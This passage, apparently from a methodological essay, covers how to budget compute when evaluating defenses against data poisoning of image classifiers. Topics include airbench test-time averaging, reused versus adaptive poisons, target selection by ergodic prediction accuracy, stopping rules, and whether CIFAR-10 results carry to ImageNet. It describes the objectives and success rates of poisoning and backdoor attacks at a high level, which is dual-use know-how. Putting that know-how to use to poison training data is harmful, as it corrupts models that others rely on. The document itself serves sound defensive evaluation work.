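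Airbench classifies each test image by averaging the network's outputs over six versions of it, and the three mirrored versions carry half of the total weight. In the baseline tests of Schwarzschild and colleagues, mirroring the target cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%. An attack could therefore fail under airbench because of the averaging, even if the network misclassifies the original target image. The evaluator can switch the averaging off, which lowers airbench94's clean accuracy to 93.2%.

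Jordan doesn't test poisoned data, and poisoning researchers don't appear to have adopted airbench. Developers still change the recipes with only accuracy and speed in mind. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an automated search cut airbench96's training time from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds on a different setup from Jordan's, partly by training for 42 epochs instead of 45. The search accepted a change only if average accuracy stayed at 96% or above. That test wouldn't detect a change in how easily the network learns from poisons.

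An evaluator can still use airbench if the attacker crafts the poisons on the airbench network and the evaluator repeats some of the comparisons with ordinary training. Crafting then takes more compute than training the victim. By the earlier estimate, gradient matching takes the equivalent of 20 epochs per target, while the victim trains for 10.

FFCV is a data-loading library that delivers images to the GPU faster. It interferes less with the experiment because it can leave the network, the optimizer and the number of epochs unchanged.

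### Reusing poisons, models and baseline results

Downloading published poisons saves the time needed to craft them, which varies widely between attacks. When eight victim models train on each poisoned dataset for 40 epochs, crafting accounts for about 6% of the computation with gradient matching and 97% with MetaPoison. Using pretrained models saves a fixed amount of training, such as the 400 epochs used to train each feature extractor that Schwarzschild and colleagues offer on their website.

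Reused poisons can't show how a defense would hold up against an adaptive attack, because of what the crafting algorithm optimizes. It searches for poisoned images X that minimize

L(target, attacker's label; model trained on X by procedure A)

where L is small when the trained model gives the target the attacker's label. A defense replaces A with another procedure, B. An adaptive attacker would repeat the search with B in the formula, and might find images that look quite different. The published poisons solve the old problem, so their failure shows only that one solution for A isn't also a solution for B.

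Published poisons are a good first screen. If they still work against a defense, the defense has already failed, and the evaluator can skip the compute-heavy adaptive attack. The result is less informative if the poisons don't work.

Old poisons may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) found that success rates dropped significantly when the attacker and the victim used different data augmentation. A defense whose code includes an unusual augmentation could therefore look effective against downloaded poisons just because its augmentation differs from the attacker's.

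Abad and colleagues also call for leaderboards of verified results, so that researchers can compare a new defense with older ones without running the older ones again. This avoids a lot of computation when those runs would take 170 GPU-days. But a comparison with a published rate is paired only if the leaderboard gives the outcome of every trial, and the training recipe has to match exactly. The recipe can be unclear even in the existing benchmark, where Schwarzschild and colleagues label the from-scratch network for TinyImageNet VGG11 on their website but describe a VGG16 in their paper.

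A small control experiment can catch large mismatches. The evaluator trains 20 undefended victims on the shared poisons and compares the attack's success rate with the published one. If the published rate is 45% over 100 trials and all trials are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so the comparison would detect a gap of 30 points but not one of 10.

### Pilots and stopping rules

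A pilot is a small experiment that evaluators run to decide whether the full one is worth running. With perhaps 20 trainings, they can discover that the attack doesn't work on undefended victims or that the defense crashes.

Clean networks can also provide information about the targets before any crafting takes place. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 airplane images with each of the nine possible wrong labels and trained eight victims per case. In 58.67% of the 900 cases all eight attacks succeeded, while in 17.44% fewer than 40% did. They then looked for measurements on clean networks that would predict the difference. The simplest is ergodic prediction accuracy, the share of correct predictions for one test image over M clean networks and N epochs of training:

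EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N)

An image has an EPA near 1 if networks classify it correctly from early in training, whatever their random starting weights. An image whose predicted label keeps changing during training has a low EPA and should be easier to poison. The results supported this, with an average poisoning success rate of 93.83% for images with low EPA and rates as low as 47.28% in some classes for images with high EPA.

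Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each on CIFAR-10, a total of 4,000 epochs. Training the victims for the 900 cases took 288,000 epochs. The same clean networks give a score for every image in the test set, so adding targets requires no more training.

EPA doesn't depend on which wrong label the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues propose a poisoning distance:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x_t; w − ηg) = y_p}

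Here w is the weights of a clean network, x_t is the target and y_p is the attacker's label. The gradient of the loss on the target with that label is g, so −g is the direction in weight space that reduces this loss fastest. The distance δ is the length of the shortest single step in that direction that makes the network give the target the attacker's label. Computing δ requires a trained network but no poisons or retraining.

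They recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones is a limited threat. For a defense, the worst case is the targets that are easiest to poison. These also make efficient trials, because the attack nearly always works on them without the defense, so a failure with it is evidence that the defense worked. But the resulting success rate doesn't apply to randomly chosen targets. An evaluator who draws half of the targets from each end of the EPA range should report the two groups separately.

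A rule for ending the experiment early can save time without biasing the conclusion, provided the evaluator writes it down beforehand. For example, showing that the success rate is below 5% takes 72 trials in which every attack fails. An evaluator who plans 72 trials can therefore stop at the first successful attack, because the claim can no longer be made. On average, the experiment then ends after five trials if the true success rate is 20%, ten if it is 10%, and about 50 if it is 1%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of wrongly claiming that it is lower is 2.5%, the same as without the rule.

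Stopping at the first success gives a poor estimate of the success rate. When the true rate is 10%, dividing one success by the number of trials gives about 26% on average, because some experiments end after one or two trials. The evaluator should report that the defense missed its goal and after how many trials, and should not convert this into a success rate.

An evaluator comparing two defenses can check the results once halfway through and once at the end. Requiring a p-value below about 2.9% at each check, instead of 5%, keeps the overall chance of a false finding near 5%.

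### The small dataset as the largest saving

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels. One epoch therefore involves about 1,250 times as many pixels as an epoch on CIFAR-10. Almost every evaluator uses a small benchmark such as CIFAR-10 instead, which reduces computation more than any other single measure in this section.

The size of the dataset affects poisoning even when the poisoned share stays at 1%. The fuller results of Schwarzschild and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with each attack in its original setup, show no consistent trend:

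| Attack | 500 images | 2,500 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 67% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 98% | 82% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 2% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 43% | 55% | 53% |

With 500 images, convex polytope is the strongest attack and the clean-label backdoor the weakest, but with 50,000 the backdoor is stronger than convex polytope. Because the setups differ between attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with all four attacks in the transfer-learning benchmark and again found no common trend. Convex polytope peaked at 33% with 2,500 images and dropped to 4% with 50,000, while feature collision moved between 2% and 23% without a clear direction.

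Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the term "poisoning overfitting" for one half of this pattern, in which an attack grows weaker as the training set shrinks while the poisoned share stays constant. The network can memorize a few patched images individually without learning that the patch determines the label.

Their evidence comes from Deep Partition Aggregation, the certified defense that splits the data among many models. They resized ImageNet to 64 by 64 pixels and put a one-pixel trigger on 0.1% of the images. A single model trained on all the data had an attack success rate of 67.36%. When they divided the data among 16 models, each trained on about the same share of poisons, the rate fell to 0.35%. With a 16-by-16-pixel trigger on 0.3% of the images, the rate was above 99% with either one model or 16.

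The models in that comparison differed in more than dataset size. The 16 models were also narrower and voted on each label, and top-choice accuracy on clean images fell from 52.53% to 18.29%. Not every attack overfits, since convex polytope grows stronger on smaller sets. Wang and Feizi treat the effect as a property of a particular attack and learning method. An evaluator therefore can't correct for dataset size with a general formula.

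The number of classes also limits the attacker. A clean-label attack that alters images of one class can poison at most 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.1% of ImageNet. Using Narcissus on ImageNet, Abad and colleagues could not match the poison rates of the other attacks, even by poisoning an entire class.

Researchers use two compromises between CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet. One is to use fewer classes, such as the 12 in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*. The images are still ImageNet photographs, but each class makes up about 8% of the data instead of 0.1%. The other is to shrink the images, as Wang and Feizi did. They kept all 1,000 classes and trained for 20 epochs instead of 100, using a learning-rate schedule designed for short training. A standard-width ResNet-50 reached 50.72% accuracy after 3.4 hours on one RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, so a hundred such runs would take about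 two weeks.

### Whether results carry over to ImageNet

Abad and colleagues compared defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and their results give reasons to doubt that a defense will work equally well on different datasets. They scored each defense on how much its attack success rate changed between datasets, and most varied considerably. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had scores near zero, which should mean that they behave the same on all three datasets.

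On ImageNet, I-BAU and Trap and Replace reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, and PDB failed completely. Their scores were still good because the measure includes only the attack success rate, and a model that can't classify anything rarely outputs the attacker's label.

The ranking of defenses also changed between datasets. NAD, which fine-tunes a poisoned model using a second model, had the best overall results on CIFAR-100 but ruined clean accuracy on ImageNet. Metasift ruined clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it kept clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%, depending on the network, with an attack success rate of at most about 1%. It was the only defense that worked on ImageNet, and an evaluator who used CIFAR-100 to choose which defenses to test there would have discarded it.

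Default settings may explain part of this, for both NAD and Metasift. But the results show that a defense and its settings can't simply be moved from a small dataset to a large one.

Attacks sometimes carry over better to larger images. Geiping and colleagues crafted poisons for ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours, using a publicly available pretrained network. With 0.05% of the training images altered by at most 8 steps per color value, the attack succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. They used ten targets with one retraining each, so the rate is eight successes in ten, with a 95% Wilson interval of 49% to 94%. The interval is wide, but the result shows that gradient matching is not limited to tiny images.

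The success rates of other attacks vary widely between benchmarks. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope on models trained from scratch, and it succeeded in 3% of trials on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and in 44% on TinyImageNet with a VGG16. The TinyImageNet result comes from only 25 trials, but the lower end of its Wilson interval is still 27%. Dropping the attack from a defense test because it rarely succeeds on CIFAR-10 would have meant missing a serious threat on the larger dataset.

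The fraction of the class that is poisoned may be part of the explanation. On TinyImageNet, the attacker alters 250 images, which are 0.25% of the data but half of their class. On ImageNet, 0.05% of the data is also about half a class. The 500 images altered on CIFAR-10 are 1% of the data but only a tenth of their class. The networks differ too, so this remains a guess until someone varies the fraction within the class and keeps everything else fixed.

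Even variants of a single attack can rank differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* compares several variants of its method. One had consistently high success rates on CIFAR-10, but they fell sharply on ImageNet. Another was weaker in some CIFAR-10 tests but consistently better on ImageNet. A researcher who chose between them using only CIFAR-10 could easily have picked the one that does worse on ImageNet.

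### A plan for 500 short trainings

An evaluator wants to test a new filter against gradient matching in the from-scratch setting, and has enough GPU time to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 500 times for 40 epochs each. At 15 seconds per epoch, this is about 83 hours. Crafting a gradient-matching attack takes half as long as a training run, crafting an adaptive attack takes as long as a full run, and the filter adds almost no time.

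| Stage | What the evaluator runs | Cost in trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | One clean network for crafting | 1 |
| Pilot | 16 targets, each with an undefended victim and one victim for each of two filter settings | 56 |
| Clean data | Five networks with the filter and five without | 10 |
| Main test | 100 new targets, each with one undefended and one defended victim | 250 |
| Adaptive attack | New poisons for 40 of these targets, each with one defended victim | 80 |
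| Full-length check | Ten of the main targets, each with both kinds of victim trained for 200 epochs | 100 |

The total is 497, which leaves three trainings for crashes. Each target gets one retraining per condition because crafting is fast compared with training.

The main test can show whether the filter greatly reduces the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know about it. If the rate falls from 80% to 30%, the 95% margin of error on the 50-point difference is about 12 points, even without pairing. The ten clean networks are enough to detect a loss of clean accuracy of about half a point. The adaptive test is less precise because it has only 40 attacks. A measured success rate of 50% would have a margin of 15 points, and if all 40 attacks failed, the true rate could still be almost 9%. Ten full-length pairs can reveal only a very large effect of the shorter training.

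The evaluator can't use this plan to rank the filter against a second defense, but could do so by dropping the adaptive attack and the full-length check, which would free 180 trainings. Tuning the second defense in the pilot would take 32 of these, and testing it on the same 100 poisoned datasets would take another 100. If the outcomes for the two defenses have a correlation of 0.5, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 10%. The ranking would apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the defenses.

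Neither version of the plan provides evidence about ImageNet. If compute scales with pixel count, the entire budget would cover 16 epochs on ImageNet, less than half of one 40-epoch training. At the speed Wang and Feizi report for the shrunken ImageNet, 83 hours would cover about 24 trainings, or 12 targets with and without the filter. Twelve targets are too few for a useful success rate. But a single defended run on clean data, which takes about 4% of the budget, would reveal a collapse in clean accuracy like the ones on the full ImageNet.
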